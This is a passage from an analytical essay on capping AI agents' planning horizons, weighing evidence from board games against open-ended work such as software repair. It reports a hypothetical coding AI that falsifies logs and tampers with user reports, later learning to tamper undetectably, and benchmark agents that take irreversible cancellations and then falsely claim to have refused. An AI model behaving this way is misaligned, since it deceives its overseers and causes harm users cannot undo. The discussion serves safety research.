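Dr.Credit isn't a strict cap, because every research turn in both versions also received credit for the quality of the final report. In a separate test, the researchers removed either that credit or the judge's credit from the research turns. They give results for three of the benchmarks:

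| Credit for research turns | DeepRubric | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge (γ = 0) and final result | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 65.5 |
| Judge (γ = 0.95) and final result | 68.0 | 78.0 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
| Judge only (γ = 0) | 69.4 | 76.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| Final result only | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 62.0 |

The judge-only agent is the most informative about a cap on the planning horizon. It beat the agent that learned only from final results on all three benchmarks, and scored 2.3 points lower on average than the agent that learned from both the judge and final results. It still received a reward for the finished report, but only on the turn when it wrote the report, which a one-turn horizon allows.

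This agent still breaks MONA's rule about outcomes in two ways. The judge sees the page that the agent's action returned, which seems fairly harmless if an inspector can check the page. Searches also earn credit from what the agent does in later turns, which a one-turn cap should prevent.

Two effects of the way credit was calculated could also each explain some of the 1.8-point difference between the two values of γ. Zhu and colleagues put the judged credits on a common scale and then added up the discounted later ones without rescaling the total, so an early turn in a long attempt could get much larger judged credit relative to its credit for the final report. Searches also already received credit from later page visits, so adding discounted later credits partly counted those visits twice.

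This result can be reconciled with the losses from discounting in ProCredit, because a short horizon does less harm when each turn's contribution is visible immediately. ProCredit gave no immediate reward to a turn that only looked something up, so the turn's credit depended on later rewards. In Dr.Credit, the judge rewards useful information as soon as the agent finds it.

Web research is unusually well suited to an overseer's approval because a page either supports something on the rubric or doesn't, and the value of a useful page is mostly independent of the others. In the shop repair, by contrast, the value of an early test depends on whether a later edit brings the bug back. A judge would have to predict that, and a list of what the finished shop should do might not help much. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' experiments with turn limits, a strong model's ratings of individual actions were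 not consistently a good guide.

A model can manage the large number of judgements required. Zhu and colleagues' figures imply about 1.5 million over 200 training steps, yet training took 15% less time than training on final results alone, partly because the agent learned to finish in fewer turns.

### When the judge's credit still needs the outcome

An overseer's approval can help most when an agent almost never succeeds, because it is then hard to tell from final results which actions were useful. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined early attempts by a small model at several long tasks. The model failed 96.5% of the time, and in 85.6% of groups of attempts at the same task, every attempt failed. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave a useful signal, such as a correctly completed step. Approval could therefore speed up early learning even if it limits how good the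 agent eventually becomes.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, found large gains from judging each step of tasks up to 50 steps long. They asked a general-purpose model whether each step had made progress and added its answer to that step's credit with a discount factor of zero, so judgments of later steps did not affect it. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on the household chores in ALFWorld, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on the shopping tasks in WebShop. However, the agent was still rewarded for the final result, and the judge knew whether each attempt had succeeded. The gains therefore show that step-by-step judgments work well alongside outcome rewards, but they don't show that judgments can replace those rewards.

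WebShop shows what the final result can add to a judge's scores. An agent succeeds there only by choosing the right options and buying the product. Before training, the agent usually chose the wrong options and bought the wrong products, so the judge gave low scores to choosing options and buying. It gave much higher scores to searching and going back. Fan and colleagues realized that training on these scores would lead the agent to browse more and buy less.

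The fix was to compare each purchase only with other purchases, and each search only with other searches. The judge's credit then helped the agent choose between products, while the agent learned when to stop browsing and buy from the reward for the final result. Under a strict one-turn cap, it would have to learn when to buy from the overseer's approval as well. The overseer would then need to recognize when buying is better than another search, even though nearly all the purchases it had seen so far were bad.

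## Which differences between games and open-ended work change the estimate?

Open-ended work is less predictable than a board game, lets an agent do more in each step, draws on what people already know and usually involves weaker competition. Because of these differences, capping an agent's planning horizon should reduce its performance less than the game results imply. But open-ended work also involves metrics that an agent can tamper with, irreversible actions and facts hidden from the agent, which should make the reduction larger.

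### Is the world too unpredictable for long plans?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI with only short-term goals will stay competitive. They questioned the hypothesis that in several key domains only AI with long-term goals will be powerful, so that any company or country that used only short-term AI would fall far behind.

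Their thought experiment compares two firms. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. In the other firm, an AI is the chief executive and follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the board sticks with it. The strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that nobody can justify without an enormous tree of moves and replies.

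Barak and Edelman expect an AI chief executive to have little advantage. The further ahead people try to predict a complex system such as the weather, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb. Extra ability might help so little because errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who starts with measurements ten times as accurate can predict log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings further ahead before reaching the same error, which is 6.6 days. Another tenfold improvement adds only the same 6.6 days. Chess has no such limit because its rules are exact, so games may overstate what an agent loses when it can't plan far ahead.

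The essay also cites test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The essay argues that if fast information processing were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence because executives' scores rise with firm size in the same data, and firms also choose leaders for other qualities, which lowers the average score. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman agreed that this point might be the weakest in the essay.

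Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification as short-term goals, and goals such as maximizing a company's value over a decade as long-term. Their argument therefore supports ending an agent's optimization horizon when its task ends, as with Cohen's boxed agent, but it has little bearing on a one-turn horizon within a forty-turn repair. The online shop's software is also far more predictable than the weather.

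In the discussion of the essay, one critic replied that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that settle into a stable pattern. Wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time, so an agent can benefit from accumulating them. Barak answered that the long run has a predictable part, which a simple rule predicts about as well as any other method, and a chaotic part, which is noise.

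Unpredictability can make it less useful to simulate many steps, but an agent can still benefit from preparing for distant outcomes. For example, nobody can predict which later edit will bring back a tax bug in a shop's code, but a test for the bug will catch it whichever edit does. If simple rules capture most of that benefit, an overseer can reward an agent for following them, so even a short optimization horizon might lose little of it.

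### Short-term measures that stop working

*Mechanism 1*, a comment on the essay, describes how an optimization horizon could lengthen without anyone wanting an AI with long-term goals. Suppose a company trains a coding AI on what happens in the first hour after its code goes live, including how much computing power the code uses and what users report. The AI may learn to falsify the logs or interfere with the reports. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI not to do it, the training now depends on events weeks after the action. The AI may learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever notice.

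A developer who keeps the cap can't repair a bad measure this way. They can still judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain it, but according to the comment, running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it, especially when the engineer is better than the reviewer. A Go program can't falsify the result of a game, so the evidence from games leaves out this drawback of the cap.

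The size of this drawback is hard to estimate. The comment includes a "wild" guess of 40% that such tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the methods of 2022. Edelman objected that, for this to happen, companies would have to ignore the problem the comment describes. A misaligned AI would hurt its own employer, much as a dishonest accountant would, and companies already pay to avoid such harm. The reply was that competition would still push many companies towards the easy fix.

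### Does training get too expensive as the horizon grows?

If long horizons are too expensive to train on, uncapped rivals will have short horizons too, and a cap will be only a small disadvantage. Barak and Edelman point out that when any action can lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful training signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 13% of 40-step attempts avoid one, but fewer than one in 28,000 200-step attempts do. Barak added in the discussion that if training costs rise quickly with the horizon and returns diminish, the most economical horizon could stay short for a long time.

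Chess programs avoid part of this problem because they can return to a position and try another move. Software agents can often do the same, although Barak and Edelman say it is impossible in the real world. A developer can copy the shop's code, let an agent break it and start again. The shop's customers and suppliers can't be reset, so the argument is stronger for running a company than for repairing its website. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete has also grown quickly since 2022, which counts against a fixed limit on how far ahead it is worth planning.

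Direct tests on messy work are still scarce. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real shop and café where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. Experiments like these could usefully compare an AI manager rewarded for each week's results with one rewarded for the year's.

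### How much fits into one step?

One turn of text can hold anything from a single command to a plan for a month's work, so a ten-turn cap can stop one agent early and make no difference to another. If the tax repair takes 40 operations, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a test, the cap would stop an agent that does one operation per turn but not one that does four per turn.

| How the agent works | Operations per turn | Turns needed | Result with a ten-turn cap |
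| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One command at a time | 1 | 40 | Stops a quarter of the way through |
| Small batches | 4 | 10 | Finishes on the last turn |
| Longer scripts | 10 | 4 | Finishes with six turns left |

The agent can't always choose the option in the last row. If it has to see a result before deciding what to do next, it needs another turn, unless it can foresee the possible results and write a script that handles each one.

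*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports an episode in which two versions of an agent used a robot arm to put a bowl in place. The version that made one movement per model call and then looked at new camera images solved the task on its 17th call. The version that wrote short programs combining several movements solved it on its sixth, with less than a fifth of the tokens. A ten-call cap would have stopped only the first version. This is a single episode, though it was chosen to be close to the median cost for each version.

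In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how many actions to take in each decision. The agent could make only a fixed number of decisions, but each could contain one, two, four or eight actions, which it carried out without seeing the results in between. In Sokoban, it had six decisions and made about 30 moves per attempt.

Planning more actions per step can lead to mistakes. In one Sokoban puzzle, an agent that always planned four moves at a time miscounted its pushes and got a box stuck in a corner. An agent that chose how many moves to plan each time checked the board again after the risky push, planned longer sequences where the moves were safe, and solved the same puzzle in four decisions. Across seven settings, choosing the number of actions each time raised success by 3 to 16 percentage points over the best fixed number, with fewer decisions on average.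 So an agent can get around much of a turn limit by combining actions, but this works best when it can identify which actions are safe to combine.

Developers have reason to combine actions even without a cap. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that the model rereads its context every turn, so reading several files in one turn costs less than reading them over several turns. Counting operations instead of turns wouldn't fully solve the problem for a regulator. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) counts the commands agents write within one action, but counts a command inside a loop only once, however many times the loop runs.

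The number of turns also varies for less useful reasons. In one set of tasks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a Gemma model averaged 18 turns when it reasoned before acting and 109 when it didn't, largely because without reasoning it kept retrying failed actions. A 30-turn cap would seem mild for the model with reasoning and severe without it.

Evidence from games therefore probably overstates how much a turn limit hurts an agent that can adapt to it. There is strong evidence that step size varies, but less on how much performance agents keep when they have to use large steps.

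### What if the model already knows how to plan?

AlphaGo Zero had to learn all of its foresight from the results of its own games. A language model is first trained on text in which people describe projects, mistakes and their consequences, so it may already be able to prepare for distant outcomes without ever receiving a reward for doing so.

This knowledge comes from training on a vast amount of text with a very short-horizon objective, predicting the next token. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, reading a trillion tokens of training text would take about 500,000 years. (The essay says five million, apparently by mistake.) They infer that a model will learn many of its basic abilities before it starts any particular job.

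Sam Marks took the point further on Edelman's comment page with the example of a model trained to imitate human-written business plans, each labeled by quality. The model could plausibly write plans as good as an expert's, even though it was trained only to predict text. Edelman at first thought that a system aiming at long-term profit should count as having a long-term goal, then accepted that it might be a middle ground between short-term and long-term AI. Marks also warned that such a model might do something catastrophic if it happened to acquire enough power, despite never having planned to.

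Later rewards are still useful in training after a model has been pretrained. The pretrained agents in Ma and colleagues' AppWorld experiments completed fewer tasks when training discounted later rewards. A small pretrained model can also choose badly at the start of a long task. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions by moving link by link through a network of facts. When it took whichever link looked best next, it often entered a dead end on its first move and rarely recovered. Simulating a few links ahead helped. The different methods of choosing links did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the first move was forced to be a bad one.

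In that experiment, ordinary reasoning means picking the step with the best immediate score. A larger model that reasons freely probably does better, so the result is more a reason for caution about small models than a measure of current models' knowledge.

Imitation is also limited, at least in principle, because people's plans can only teach a model to plan about as well as people do. But AlphaGo Zero became better than any human by learning from results. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way for a short-sighted model to go further. In January, a developer asks the model to predict what it will forecast in February about whether the tax fix will still work in December, and rewards it in February for being close. In February the model predicts its March forecast, and so on until the last forecast, which the developer compares with what happened.

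The real outcome then influences earlier forecasts one month at a time, much as a distant reward spreads backwards through MuZero's value estimates. Each forecast receives its reward within a month. But the model would also learn about outcomes a year away, so a regulator would have to decide whether the method still counts as short-horizon training.

Evidence from games overstates how much a short optimization horizon hurts a pretrained agent on work that people already do well and write about. This claim is fairly well supported, since chatbots became useful through training that rewarded one response at a time. There is almost no evidence either way for work beyond human ability.

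### Does a small edge decide the outcome?

In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a small advantage in each game becomes a larger one over many games. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games. In ordinary business, a coding agent that completes slightly fewer repairs than its rival can still find customers, especially if it is cheaper or easier to trust.

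One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay worried that this wouldn't be enough, because nearly everyone might still choose AI trained on long horizons even if its advantage were as small as that from 50% more computing power. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 50% more training would be worth about 88 Elo points, enough to win 62% of games. A player with that edge would usually win a long match, but in a market the capped product might still sell at a slightly lower price.

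A market is more like a game when the runner-up gets little or nothing. In high-speed trading, the second-fastest firm may get nothing from an opportunity. A bidding contest or lawsuit also usually has one winner, and in a war or a cyberattack the opponent looks for whatever the capped system overlooks. Most software, by contrast, has many buyers with different needs, and customers rarely switch suppliers over a small difference in quality.

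Small advantages also matter more when a developer can build on them. If an AI company uses its agents to build better agents, and the uncapped ones improve 2% faster each month, the gap grows to about 27% in a year and 61% in two. A cap that makes little difference in a single comparison could therefore leave the company far behind over time.

However, a cap on planning horizons could help sell a product if customers distrust software whose strategy nobody can explain. Barak and Edelman doubt that corporate boards would blindly follow an AI with such a strategy.

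Elo losses in Go and chess therefore probably overstate the commercial damage a cap would do in ordinary markets, though not in contests. This conclusion rests mostly on economic common sense, since nobody seems to have measured what customers do when one supplier caps its agents and another doesn't.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A Go program can't take back a move, but the worst outcome is a lost game, and it can play again. If an agent repairing a shop's software deletes old tax records, the owner may need them months later and have no copy. The deletion might look like progress at first, because the tests run faster without the records.

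This should make foresight more valuable. A one-step simulation would show passing tests and no problem. An agent that searches only a few steps ahead would need either a value function that detects the danger or a habit of making backups. A low turn limit could increase the risk by leaving no turns for a backup.

Sokoban, with its irreversible pushes, is the best test of this argument among the games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use it to study planning for this reason. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that its baseline agents, which had no world model, solved fewer than 60% of Sokoban puzzles after a billion training steps. But irreversible moves evidently don't always require search during play, since the trained MuZero did well at Sokoban without it.

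MuZero could make puzzles unsolvable as many times as it needed to while learning to recognize dead ends. Nobody would let an agent repeatedly delete shops' tax records to learn which mistakes can't be undone, so it would have to learn from simulations, human text or an overseer. Any of these could omit the particular danger it later meets.

Current agents often fail at this even without a cap. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a travel agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should check that a window seat is available before it cancels. Some agents in the benchmark took the irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused the task. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents sometimes cancelled something after seeing only part of a list. In 63% of the cases where one Qwen model went ahead, it told the user about another possible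 match only after the cancellation had gone through.

The agents could have avoided these mistakes by looking one step ahead, which they were free to do, so limiting them to one step would have reduced their performance little here. Requiring an agent to consult a person before it deletes or cancels anything might even improve its performance. So evidence from games probably understates how much shallow search harms performance where the damage appears late, but there is little evidence for this, and the Sokoban results are evidence against a large effect.

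### Facts the agent can't see

Chess and Go players see the whole board. This matters for search depth because the guarantee behind shallow search assumes a value function can assign the right value to each situation. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show that shallow search can fail when players hide information from each other, even if every value is correct.

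Their example is rock-paper-scissors with one change, which is that any round involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices have the same expected value:

- Rock loses 1 to paper (40%) and wins 2 against scissors (20%), for −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.
- Paper wins 1 against rock (40%) and loses 2 to scissors (20%), for 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.
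- Scissors loses 2 to rock (40%) and wins 2 against paper (40%), for −0.8 + 0.8 = 0.

A program that looks one move ahead and then uses a perfect value function assigns zero to rock, paper and scissors alike. These values give it no basis for choosing the 40-40-20 mixture over playing rock every time. But an opponent who notices the constant rock will switch to paper and win every round. The worst-case formula for shallow search predicts no loss here, because the value function has no error.

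Brown and colleagues found a remedy that keeps the search shallow. When their program reaches its depth limit, it lets the imagined opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations it can't tell apart, and the program must find a strategy that works against all of the opponent's options. With no more than ten strategies for the opponent, the program beat two earlier top poker programs on an ordinary four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Search depth can therefore be limited even in games with hidden information, but the usual value function isn't enough.

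The remedy relies on exact rules and a two-player contest, but in most office work nobody is trying to guess the agent's next move. The hidden facts are more like which employee knows why the shop rounds its tax down, and finding them uses up turns. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents act on behalf of patients, hides the facts that the agent needs and allows 150 actions, a limit meant to stop agents from trying everything. A tighter limit would let an agent ask fewer questions, and it can't learn the missing facts by planning more.

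Asking a question also brings no immediate gain. A one-step search can still choose to ask, but only if its value function assigns a higher value to having more information. A Go program never has to learn this because the whole board is visible. It is unclear how well language models have learned it, and it is a discouraging sign that some agents cancelled something after reading only half a list.

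### Which way each difference points

The directions below refer to the cost that someone would infer from games alone.

| Difference | Effect on the estimate from games | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable world | Overstates the cost of a shallow search, and of a cap at the end of a task | Weak to moderate for plans lasting years; little bearing on a forty-turn repair |
| Short-term measures that agents can game | Understates the cost of keeping a short optimization horizon | Weak; a plausible argument with no measurements |
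| Training that gets harder with length | Overstates the cost of a short optimization horizon if rivals can't afford long ones | Weak; tasks have kept getting longer, and developers can reset software |
| Variable step size | Overstates the cost of a turn limit | Strong that turns vary in size; moderate that agents keep their performance |
| Knowledge from human text | Overstates the cost of a short optimization horizon | Moderate for familiar work; very weak beyond human ability |
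| Less direct rivalry | Overstates the commercial cost of any cap, except in contests | Moderate; mostly economic reasoning |
| Irreversible actions | Understates the cost of a shallow search or a low turn limit | Weak; Sokoban points the other way |
| Hidden information | Understates the cost of a shallow search or a low turn limit | Strong against opponents who adapt; weak for ordinary work |
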